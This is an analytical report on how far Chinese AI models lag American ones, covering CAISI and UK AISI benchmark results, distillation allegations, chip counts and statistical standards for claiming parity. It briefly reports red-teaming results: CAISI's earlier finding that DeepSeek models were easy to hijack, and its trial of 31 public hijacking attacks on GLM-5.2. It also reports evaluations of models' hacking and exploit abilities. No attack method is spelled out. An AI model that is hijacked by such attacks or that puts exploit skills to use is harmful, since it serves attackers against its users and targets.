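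CAISI's own scores were less one-sided than the department's press statement. DeepSeek V3.1 was far behind in hacking but only about 1 point below the best American model on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test. Readers can tell from the statement alone which conclusion the department wanted to stress, but not how large the gap was.

Critics can also object that PortBench is private. CAISI could have built it around a known weakness of Chinese models, or scored it wrongly, and outsiders couldn't tell. CAISI settled on its benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results, so it couldn't have dropped tests because that model did well on them. But the benchmarks it chose could still have favored American models from the start.

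CAISI's July results for GLM-5.2 cover nine capability benchmarks, of which CAISI describes only PortBench as non-public. If the four domains in the results count equally, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of 13 points, or 9 points without PortBench. By this rough measure, the private test accounts for nearly a third of the difference in raw scores. The Chinese model would still be well behind without it, mainly because of its scores on hacking tests that anyone can run.

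CAISI developed five of the nine benchmarks itself, and they don't all favour American models. Three of the five are the mathematics contests, on which GLM-5.2 was within 1.4 points of GPT-5.5. An agency that wanted to make Chinese models look weak would have had little reason to keep those three.

CAISI has also published findings favourable to Chinese developers. For example, it found that V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on most benchmarks. In September 2025 it criticised DeepSeek's models for being easy to hijack, but when it later tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, none worked, and it reported that the model was probably more robust than other open-weight models.

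The strongest support for CAISI's cyber result comes from UK AISI, which used its own narrow tasks and also found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6. The two institutes work together and their governments are allies, so this isn't neutral confirmation. Still, they would have to share a bias in both their tasks and their marking to reach the same wrong answer, and Britain has less obvious reason to exaggerate an American lead.

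Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports findings by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, a state-funded institute that plays no part in American AI policy. Before GLM-5.2 came out, he found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private-test figure is close to the eight-month lag CAISI found for V4 Pro.

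Ihle's results suggest that private tests measure a real difference, because CAISI did not choose his tests. His explanation is that Chinese laboratories may train their models towards the published tests, possibly without realising it. GLM-5.2 later showed the same pattern, trailing by about seven months on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and by a year on SimpleBench, which uses trick questions to test common sense.

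SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology tasks and put it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This is one of the few independent results on biology. It is less precise than the government estimates, but it gives no reason to think that they greatly overstated China's lag or missed a Chinese lead.

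Chinese models don't always do worse on tests they haven't seen. On 19 June 2026, three days after GLM-5.2's release, Artificial Analysis published a new test of office work, such as sorting through messy files and weighing conflicting information. GLM-5.2 couldn't have been trained on it, yet it beat GPT-5.5, which was only two months old. A suite with more office work and less hacking would therefore have produced a shorter lag than CAISI's.

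CAISI's measurements are therefore more trustworthy than the political statements that accompany them. Its cyber estimates have the best outside support. Its overall estimates depend more on its choice of tests, and a reasonable evaluator using different tests could probably get estimates that differ by a few months.

### What estimates come from China?

The October 2026 article in China Daily gives more favourable estimates from two prominent Chinese experts. Zhang Yaqin's estimate is two to three months. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, called Chinese models "broadly comparable" with the leading foreign ones in basic capabilities.

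Both men have ties to Chinese institutions, just as CAISI has ties to the American government, so it is fairer to judge their estimates by what outsiders can check. Neither man names a test behind his estimate in the article. CAISI's estimate of eight months may be wrong, but critics can look up the benchmarks and rerun most of them, which they can't do with an expert's overall impression.

Zhang's figures also fit poorly with the longest published record, Epoch AI's day-by-day comparison of the two countries since 2023, which never put China's lag above 14 months or below four. He said China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough, which is longer than any lag Epoch measured, while his figure for the current gap is shorter than any. Together they imply faster progress than Epoch found. He may have had a different measure in mind, since he also described the present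 gap as about one generation of models.

Yu's account is closer to the test results. He said Chinese models were weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools, and that China still lagged in original innovation. CAISI found a similar division, with near-ties in knowledge and mathematics but wide gaps in hacking and programming, which require using tools over many steps.

Yu added that Chinese models can have an advantage on tasks in Chinese. None of the government evaluations described here tests that directly. The nearest result is from MMMLU, the multilingual knowledge test on which Kimi K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 by 4.5 points. That score averages many languages, so K2 Thinking could have led in Chinese and still trailed overall.

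## What do the scores of released models leave out?

The scores of released models leave out the models that laboratories are holding back, the help that followers get from training on the outputs of the leader's models, and the chips each country has for building the next ones. The first two omissions probably make China look closer to the United States than it is. Chip counts alone make China look further behind than it is, because they suggest a lag about twice as long as the one evaluators measure.

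### How long do laboratories hold models back?

The lag between two releases can differ from the lag in possession, which is the time between the leader finishing a model and the follower finishing an equally good one:

possession lag = release lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

Suppose the leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and the follower finishes an equally good one in September and releases it in October. The releases are six months apart, but the possession lag is eight months, because the leader held its model for three months and the follower for one. If both had waited equally long, the gap between releases would equal the possession lag.

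An American laboratory can use a model for months before the public gets one of similar strength. According to scaling01, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows that Anthropic's employees could use the model from 24 February 2026, though it may have changed before Anthropic announced it on 7 April. Anthropic then gave it only to about a dozen organisations for defensive security work, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. The public got Fable 5, a model of similar strength, on 9 June, three and a half months after Anthropic's employees could first use Mythos Preview.

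Some models are never released. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Such a model has no release date, so a comparison of released models omits it.

Chinese companies seem to wait less, but there is little evidence. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, and Moonshot AI planned the same wait for Kimi K3, according to ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026). Dating these models by the release of their weights instead of their announcement would make the gap look 11 days longer.

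It is harder to find out how long a Chinese company waits before announcing a finished model. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes a pseudonymous commentator who said Moonshot was evaluating K3 internally in April or May. If the model was finished by then, Moonshot held it for two or three months, and the two countries' holding times may roughly cancel out. But the commentator's claim is a rumour, and companies often evaluate models they are still training.

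### Does an unreleased model change the measured lag?

The usual estimate of the lag depends on when American models reached the best Chinese model's present level, so an unreleased model at the top of the field doesn't change it. As scaling01 points out, K3 was nowhere near Mythos Preview. On Epoch AI's index, K3 matched GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI had released 5.3 months earlier. The possession lag therefore depends on how long OpenAI held GPT-5.3 Codex before releasing it, which isn't known. If OpenAI held that model for three months and Moonshot held K3 for one, the possession lag was 7.3 months.

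Mythos Preview affects both the score gap and forecasts of how long China will need to catch up. scaling01 estimates that Chinese models will reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027 if they stay on their current trend. That is 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, more than 12 months after Anthropic's staff could first use it, and just under nine months after the public got Fable 5.

A change in holding times can also look like a change in progress. Suppose the follower finishes each model eight months after the leader and holds it for one month. If the leader starts holding its models for four months instead of one, the release lag falls from eight months to five, although neither country's developers have sped up or slowed down.

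scaling01 suspects that something like this made K3 look so strong in July. In his view, OpenAI and Anthropic were probably holding back their best models because the legal position was uncertain. In June, the Commerce Department had placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting off access for everyone, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Axios adds that American companies may become wary of showing their most capable models.

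K3 fell down the Artificial Analysis index over the next two months as new American models came out. This fits scaling01's explanation, but it would also have happened if the American companies had only just finished those models.

Overall, leaving out unreleased models probably makes the gap look too small. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in America could add about a month to the lag. But release dates are the right ones to compare for someone who wants to know what customers or criminals can use today.

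### How could training on a rival's answers distort a score?

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records its answers and, where possible, its reasoning, and trains a new model to imitate them. If the developer chooses mostly questions that resemble well-known tests, such as programming exercises and contest mathematics, the new model will have good examples to imitate on those tests. It will have no such examples for an unfamiliar task, so its score may drop further than the stronger model's would.

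Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives results for smaller models that learned from DeepSeek R1. All of them started from Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

| Model | MATH | AIME | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (the original) | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Copy with 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Copy with 7 billion parameters | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
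| Copy with 1.5 billion parameters | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest copy kept 86% of R1's score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. On GPQA-Diamond's science questions, it scored less than half as much as R1 and not much more than the 25% expected from guessing. Someone who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate it. But the smallest copy also did badly on AIME, another mathematics test, so copies may struggle more with harder tasks than with unfamiliar ones. The copies were also far smaller than K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

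User votes may not reveal a difference in capability. Epoch AI notes that people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although GPT-5 did quite a bit better on some benchmarks. Arena ratings from March 2026 implied that users would also prefer the best American model to the best Chinese one about 56% of the time.

Ability gained through distillation is still real. A model that learned from Claude's answers how to fix software bugs can fix them for anyone who downloads it. The score is misleading only if people assume the model is just as good at things the test didn't cover, in which case distillation makes the gap look smaller than it is.

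Ihle finds that Chinese models lag further on private tests than on public ones. Distillation would produce this pattern, but so would training towards public tests, which is Ihle's own explanation and does not require any answers from American models.

Some measures against distillation could also distort scores. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs that US agencies have given companies, including round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. The agencies suggest giving suspected accounts shallower reasoning, or switching them to a weaker model without telling them. An evaluator who runs thousands of benchmark questions through a new account could look much like a distiller. If the company then weakened its answers, the American model would score too low and the gap would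 look too small. The risk is lower for CAISI, which arranges its tests with American developers.

Anthropic has also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their users' requests to Claude, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. If users received Claude's answers, anyone testing those companies' models through their online services could sometimes have been testing Claude. Evaluators can rule this out by downloading the weights and running the model themselves, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

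### Did Chinese companies distil American models?

They very probably did, though the public evidence says much less about which models they used or how much it helped.

American companies made the first detailed accusations. Axios reports that in February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of accounts to have millions of exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. OpenAI has similarly accused people associated with Moonshot.

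The US government made its fullest statement on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They said the companies used networks of resellers, known as "transfer stations", to get around regional restrictions and hide where requests came from.

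The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale shows how much effort the companies put into collecting data, and a large amount of data may help only a little.

The statement's dates are also inconsistent. It says DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. Another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is newer still. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and given the wrong end date. For Moonshot, the list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download. Mistakes like these make the lists poor evidence of which American model contributed to which Chinese one, though they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

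Evidence from China itself is harder to dismiss. According to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese developers train models on the answers of ChatGPT and other American systems. In November, people at Chinese AI companies told The Information, a technology news site, about specialist distillation teams. One method they described was having an American model criticise the Chinese model's answers and suggest corrections, according to SBS's *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*.

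China's government rejected the September statement, calling the accusations unfounded and saying that many AI companies use distillation. In its own denial, Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. The accusation and Moonshot's explanation could both be partly true, since distillation and a better architecture can each improve the same model.

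American companies have used distillation too. Elon Musk testified that his company had distilled OpenAI's models to develop Grok, according to Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?*. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that the agencies objected specifically to unauthorised access and the extraction of restricted capabilities, and that the allegations were still contested.

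### Could Moonshot have copied Fable 5 in time for Kimi K3?

Moonshot could have used some of Fable 5's answers late in K3's training, but it had too little time to build most of the model from them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said on 22 July that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable for K3, but he published no evidence with the claim. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected to the lack of evidence.

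The main objection is that Moonshot had too little time. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute said that nobody could distil that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks. He was counting from 1 July, when Fable 5 became publicly available, to K3's announcement on 16 July. But Anthropic had first released Fable 5 on 9 June, before the export controls led it to shut off access, so Moonshot may have had a few more days.

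Two weeks might be enough to collect useful data. 80,000 Hours reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude in three months, or about 1.7 million a day. At that rate, a company would collect about 25 million in 15 days. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, or an average of 160 tokens from each of those exchanges. K3 is much larger than the models in that example and might need more data, but Moonshot could have added Fable's answers in a last round of training.

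The timing therefore makes it less likely that most of K3's ability came from Fable 5. The same reasoning doesn't apply to older Claude models, which the agencies also accuse Moonshot of using and which had been available for much longer.

### How much does distillation help?

Estimates of how much distillation helps range from a modest head start to half of the expected gap. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that people have overstated its importance. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models, so he knows the method from practice but has an interest in defending it.

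His argument rests on how developers train reasoning models. Distilled answers mostly help at the start, because a model must solve at least a few problems before it can improve. The large gains come later, from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable answers and learns from its own successes. Another model's answers don't help then. DeepSeek had already shown that the distilled start isn't essential by training a version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, though the training was less efficient and the resulting model a little odd.

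Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute similarly told Punto Informatico that distillation mainly transfers a model's style rather than its most advanced abilities. He said everyone could produce a K3 if copying were enough.

Epoch AI thinks distillation could let a developer get close to the broad abilities of frontier models with several times less computing power, but doubts that it would make up for a tenfold shortage. It describes its evidence as patchy.

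80,000 Hours reports that researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, but its models are about six and a half months behind. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives the largest estimate of distillation's effect, which is that it closes roughly half the gap. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

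80,000 Hours also credits Chinese companies with efficient designs and skilled researchers. But if distillation halves a 13-month gap, it accounts for the whole drop to six and a half months and leaves nothing for those two advantages to explain. Either distillation helps less than this, or China would be more than 13 months behind without any of the three advantages.

The estimate that China's lag could grow to about nine months may have come from DeepSeek's own staff. One source told The Information that people inside the company expected this if American companies blocked distillation completely. They put the current lag at three to six months, so losing distillation would add another three to six. DeepSeek knows what data it uses, so its staff's estimate would be the best informed, but the report of it depends on a single unnamed person.

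### Does distillation explain Kimi K3's weak hacking results?

UK AISI and CAISI found K3 far behind the best American models at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder then proposed distillation, or training on Claude's answers, as an explanation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a set of Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. A model trained on them could therefore match Claude at ordinary programming without learning to write exploits. Distillation might explain part of the gap, but K3's hacking ability was roughly what its general ability would suggest.

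K3's result on ExploitBench was less surprising than the distillation theory implies. K3 scored 32%, compared with 76% for the leading American models, but those models were also better than K3 in general. Claude Opus 4.8 is a fairer comparison, because Epoch AI's index places it within a point of K3. CAISI measured Opus 4.8 at 38% with its filters off, and since the test has only 41 tasks, a difference of 6 points could easily be chance. This is a comparison with just one American model, but it suggests that once general capability is taken into account, there is little left for distillation to explain.

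K3 was also weak on FrontierMath, although the filters do not apply to mathematics. This may be because its problems are very hard and unlike those in familiar tests, and the same could be true of ExploitBench.

Z.ai's models are also hard for the theory to explain. The agencies say that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. Its GLM-5.2 scored even lower than K3 on ExploitBench, at 24%, as the theory predicts. But two months later, Z.ai reported 54% for GLM-5.3, and Anthropic's own test supported a score close to that. If Z.ai had depended on American answers that contained few exploits, it had found another way to teach the skill. Reinforcement learning is a likely method, because a computer can check whether an exploit works.

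Moonshot may have given hacking a low priority. It published no cybersecurity results for K3. Its earlier model, K2 Thinking, was already far behind GPT-5 on one of CAISI's hacking tests in November 2025, seven months before Fable 5 and its filters came out.

### Why do analysts count chips?

Analysts count chips because a country needs computing power to train new models, test ideas and serve users. AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, according to Epoch AI, so a company with few chips can try fewer ideas. Anthropic argues that computing power is what limits Chinese laboratories, and that they have stayed close through distillation and loopholes in export controls. Anthropic would benefit from tighter rules on both, but Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, also thinks computing power is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier.

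The size of the American advantage depends on what analysts count:

| What is compared | American advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power each country has | About 16 times | 80,000 Hours |
| AI computing power each country makes | About 50 times | 80,000 Hours |
| Anthropic's spending on computing in 2025 against MiniMax's and Z.ai's combined | More than 10 times | Epoch AI |

The first two figures differ because China uses many American chips. 80,000 Hours expects them to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some legally and smuggle others, but they mostly rent them in data centres abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

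The comparison between companies leaves out giants such as Alibaba and ByteDance, so it says little about China as a whole.

### Can chip counts stand in for test scores?

Chip counts can't replace test scores, because developers differ greatly in how much ability they get from the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. R1 was only slightly weaker than o1 and came out less than two months later. By contrast, Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. An estimate of China's lag based on chips alone would be about 13 months, roughly twice the lag measured by tests.

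The figures for training also may not reflect how companies now use their chips. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that initial training on large amounts of text took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take only 7% by late 2026. Later training, which includes reinforcement learning, would rise from about 5% to 55% over the same period. Comparing models by their initial training alone would then cover only a small part of the computing power these companies use.

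Counting chips can mislead, because chips differ in several ways at once. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin R200 has twice the memory of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT and can move data to and from memory about five times as fast. Its advertised peak speed for running models is 25 times as high. The number of Huawei chips needed to replace one of Nvidia's therefore depends on the job.

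Other inputs are even weaker guides. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that industry uses nearly two-thirds of it and that power can't make up for missing chips. China's supply of researchers is a weak guide too. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

Inputs such as chips are more useful for forecasting the gap than for correcting the current estimate of it. A count of chips today doesn't show whether that estimate is too large or too small, or by how much. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because export controls would limit China's supply of chips. It was less certain about later years, when China might smuggle, rent or make more of them.

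### Did Chinese releases slow down in November 2026?

Reports in late November said that two leading Chinese developers were running late or expected to, but nearly all the details came from unnamed sources. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires data centres outside the United States to get a licence before providing Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 750 Nvidia H100 chips, and existing providers have 90 days to get licences.

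According to The Business Times, Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but hadn't done so. One source blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release to early 2027 or later. Moonshot reportedly expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it lost all its overseas computing power. SBS reports that Moonshot had already withdrawn from a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

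The delay began before the rule took effect, so the rule can't have caused it. Moonshot's forecast depends on a complete loss of access, which hadn't happened. Z.ai also released another model, GLM-5.4, that same week, and says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. A late flagship is a sign of difficulty, but only tests of released models can show whether the gap has grown.

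Longer intervals between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as the last. Suppose a country has one leading developer, and each of its models is five months behind the frontier on release day. If the frontier advances steadily, the lag grows by a month every month until the next release. The lag then averages eight months with releases every six months, and 11 months with releases every 12. Other Chinese companies' releases would reduce this effect, so a delay at Moonshot alone might barely change the national figure.

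The new restrictions might offer a test of how much China depends on American help. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets from the United States, including through distillation and smuggled chips. They argue that the important question for a slowdown is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, that will suggest the American help mattered.

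But it will be hard to tell which kind of help, because chips and American models' answers became harder to get at almost the same time. Access to those answers also hasn't been cut off completely. Chinese developers have turned to Google's Gemini models since Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. Continued Chinese progress therefore wouldn't prove that Chinese companies can manage without American models.

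## What evidence should the public ask for before accepting that a gap has closed?

Anyone who claims that a gap has closed should say what "closed" means, choose the tests before seeing the results, and let an evaluator with no stake in the answer repeat them. Similar scores on one test aren't enough, and neither is a failure to find a significant difference. Existing standards recommend most of the necessary disclosures, but they are largely voluntary, and published results rarely include these details.

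### What do existing standards ask for?

The main American guidance is NIST AI 800-2, a draft that CAISI released for comment in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and sorts them into three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. The reporting stage covers statistical uncertainty, sharing data and qualifying claims, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The draft also lists publishing transcripts, the full records of what a model did during a test, as an emerging practice.

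In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on the draft with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network has ten government members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union and Singapore but not China. The paper advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run any tests, and to check that a benchmark is neither too easy nor too small to separate the models. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it leaves the problems specific to testing agents to other documents. That limits its use here, because several of the widest gaps between American and Chinese models are on agent tasks.

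McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed the most detailed reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under STREAM, a developer reporting on a new model should state which safeguards were active during a test, how many times it ran the test, and how uncertain the scores are. The developer should also state what result would have proved its conclusion wrong, and whether it set that condition in advance. Someone who announces parity could likewise state what score gap would refute the claim.

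STREAM applies only to tests of chemical and biological capabilities, though its designers think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity and other fields. It also rates only how well a test is reported, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it fully and get full marks.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows researchers how to calculate how precisely a test can answer their question. NIST's AI 800-3, published in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a particular set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. Executive Gov, a news site about the US government, reports that the two can differ and need separate calculations. A model that solves 29 of 30 contest problems has scored 97% on that contest, but its success rate on similar problems could easily be 85%. Claims about a country's capabilities are about this general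 accuracy, so they need wider margins of error.

None of these documents is binding. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer, because its safety chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible, to measure what they are meant to measure, and to produce results that apply outside the test. But signing the code is voluntary, and the chapter covers model risks, not claims about which country is ahead.

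### Do developers report what the standards ask for?

Developers report only part of this evidence, even in their most detailed documents. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the reports on three American models from spring 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro) against STREAM. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's best performance, or the conditions that would have disproved its conclusions.

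The three companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, so they couldn't have followed it. But the researchers picked reports that were unusually detailed for the time, which suggests that typical reports were worse.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 scores for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In the 180 cases where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a score, the developers' entries included none of these settings, and the outside evaluators' entries included 17% of them on average. None of the records for the 635 benchmarks linked to a preregistration, which is a public plan made before the test.

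Some of these details may be in the original reports but left out of the database. That would still be a problem for journalists and officials, who are more likely to see the leaderboard than a technical appendix.

### What should a claim of convergence include?

Most of the eight requirements below come from these standards. The others address problems that have already distorted comparisons between the United States and China.

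1. A stated meaning of "closed". The claimant should say whether the claim concerns scores, the time lag, a fixed threshold or what the follower could do unaided, because evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

2. A suite of tests fixed in advance. Suppose a follower is really 4 points behind on each of 30 benchmarks, and the standard error of each difference is also 4 points. It will come out ahead on about five of them by chance, and a developer who chooses benchmarks afterwards can fill a chart with those five.

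3. Some held-out tasks. As Ihle's results suggest, public tests alone can make a follower look closer than it is.

4. Matched and disclosed safeguards, harness and budget. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always using the same scoring rules and graders for every model. It allows different prompts if the aim is to see each model at its best, provided that evaluators record what they changed and why.

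5. Uncertainty intervals for the lag as well as the scores. A lag of "six months" gives the same impression whether the data allow five to seven months or two to ten.

6. Several domains, with separate results for each. An average can hide a 30-point deficit in hacking behind a row of ties in mathematics.

7. Replication by a party with no stake. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the 181 cases.

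8. Persistence over more than one release. The frontier moves in jumps, so a follower tends to look closest just before the leader's next launch. A claim of parity should still hold after each side has released another major model.

A claim that a model has crossed a threshold needs less evidence than a claim that two countries' AI is equal in general, which needs all eight kinds. When Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network, one success was enough to show that it could, provided that the test was sound and the evaluators had described the conditions. Nobody needed to test it in five domains or wait for Moonshot's next model.

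The same requirements should apply to claims that a gap remains, because evaluators can pick tests that make a follower look weak as easily as developers can pick favorable ones.

### How can evaluators test for parity?

Evaluators can test for parity by setting a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and checking whether the data rule out anything larger. A finding of "no significant difference" isn't enough to show parity, because small tests often miss large differences.

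CAISI's published results for GLM-5.2 show why the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that a gap has closed. On FrontierScience, a set of difficult science problems, GPT-5.5 scored 79.0% and GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%. The published standard errors imply a standard error of about 4.2 points for the 4.5-point difference, so it isn't statistically significant. But the 95% interval runs from GLM-5.2 being about 4 points better to about 13 points worse. Z.ai could have truthfully announced that the test found no significant difference, even though the best estimate puts its model 4.5 points behind.

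An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluators assume that the models differ by at least the margin, and declare parity only if the results rule this out in both directions. In practice, they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that it lies entirely within the margin. (The figure is 90% because there are two tests, one for each direction, and each has a 5% chance of error.)

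Suppose the margin is 2 points, the observed difference is 0.7 points and its standard error is 1.3. The interval is:

0.7 ± 1.645 × 1.3 = −1.4 to 2.8

The upper end of the interval is above 2, so the test doesn't establish parity. The test has too much random error to establish parity within 2 points whatever the scores, because even an exact tie would give an interval from −2.1 to 2.1.

CyberGym, the benchmark on which GLM-5.3 leads Mythos 5, has 1,507 tasks. Evaluators would need about 5,500 such tasks to have an 80% chance of confirming that two equally good models are within 2 points of each other. They would need fewer if they compared the models task by task, since models tend to fail on many of the same ones.

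A claim that the follower has caught up, and may even be ahead, is easier to support because evaluators only have to rule out that it is more than 2 points worse. A follower that leads by 0.7 points passes, since the interval puts it at most 1.4 points behind, but one that trails by 0.7 fails, since it could be 2.8 points behind. On these numbers, GLM-5.3 would pass the one-sided test on CyberGym. But its score and its rival's probably came from different companies' tests, and passing is weak evidence if the margin was chosen after the results came out.

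The margin within which two models count as equivalent should be set before the results are known, because choosing it afterwards can determine the conclusion. On the SMT 2025 mathematics contest, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 98.7%. The 90% interval for the difference runs from GLM-5.2 being 1.1 points ahead to 2.9 points behind, so the models count as equivalent with a margin of 3 points but not with a margin of 2.

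The margin for calling two models equal should depend on what the comparison is for. If policymakers would treat a lag of under two months as parity, evaluators can convert that lag into points. The frontier on Epoch AI's index advances by about 14 points a year, so two months is about 2.3 points. Kimi K3's score on that index has a 90% interval of about 2.5 points either way. Even if K3 had tied with the best American model, evaluators couldn't have used the index to confirm parity to within two months unless the errors in the two scores largely cancelled.

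### Can models with equal scores still differ?

Two models can tie because the test is too easy or too crude to separate them. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, according to Reed and colleagues.

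Evaluators can check whether a test is able to tell models apart by including a third model that they already know is weaker. If the weaker model also ties with them, the test can't show that the other two are equal.

Two models with the same average score can also differ in reliability. Princeton University researchers point out that one agent may fail on the same tasks every time, while another with the same accuracy fails unpredictably. Suppose model A solves the same 70% of tasks every time, while model B has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If a company needs each job to succeed five times in a row, A would complete 70% of jobs and B 17%. If one success in five attempts is enough, as it may be for an attacker, A would complete 70% and B nearly 100%.

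The researchers tested 14 American models, running each task five times, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Their study included no Chinese models, so it can't show whether the two countries differ in this respect. Evaluators could find out by publishing the results of repeated runs for each task as well as the average.

### How can the public check a test that has to stay secret?

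Held-out tests are harder to game but also harder to check, as the chemistry benchmark DualChem shows. The data company Scale AI built it with CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A Scale executive said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models overfit to widely distributed tests, so the company made sure models had never been exposed to DualChem.

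That is a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders can't audit DualChem's 600 questions while Scale withholds them. Scale also built SWE-bench Pro, and when OpenAI's reviewers read that benchmark's public tasks, they judged about a third of them to be broken.

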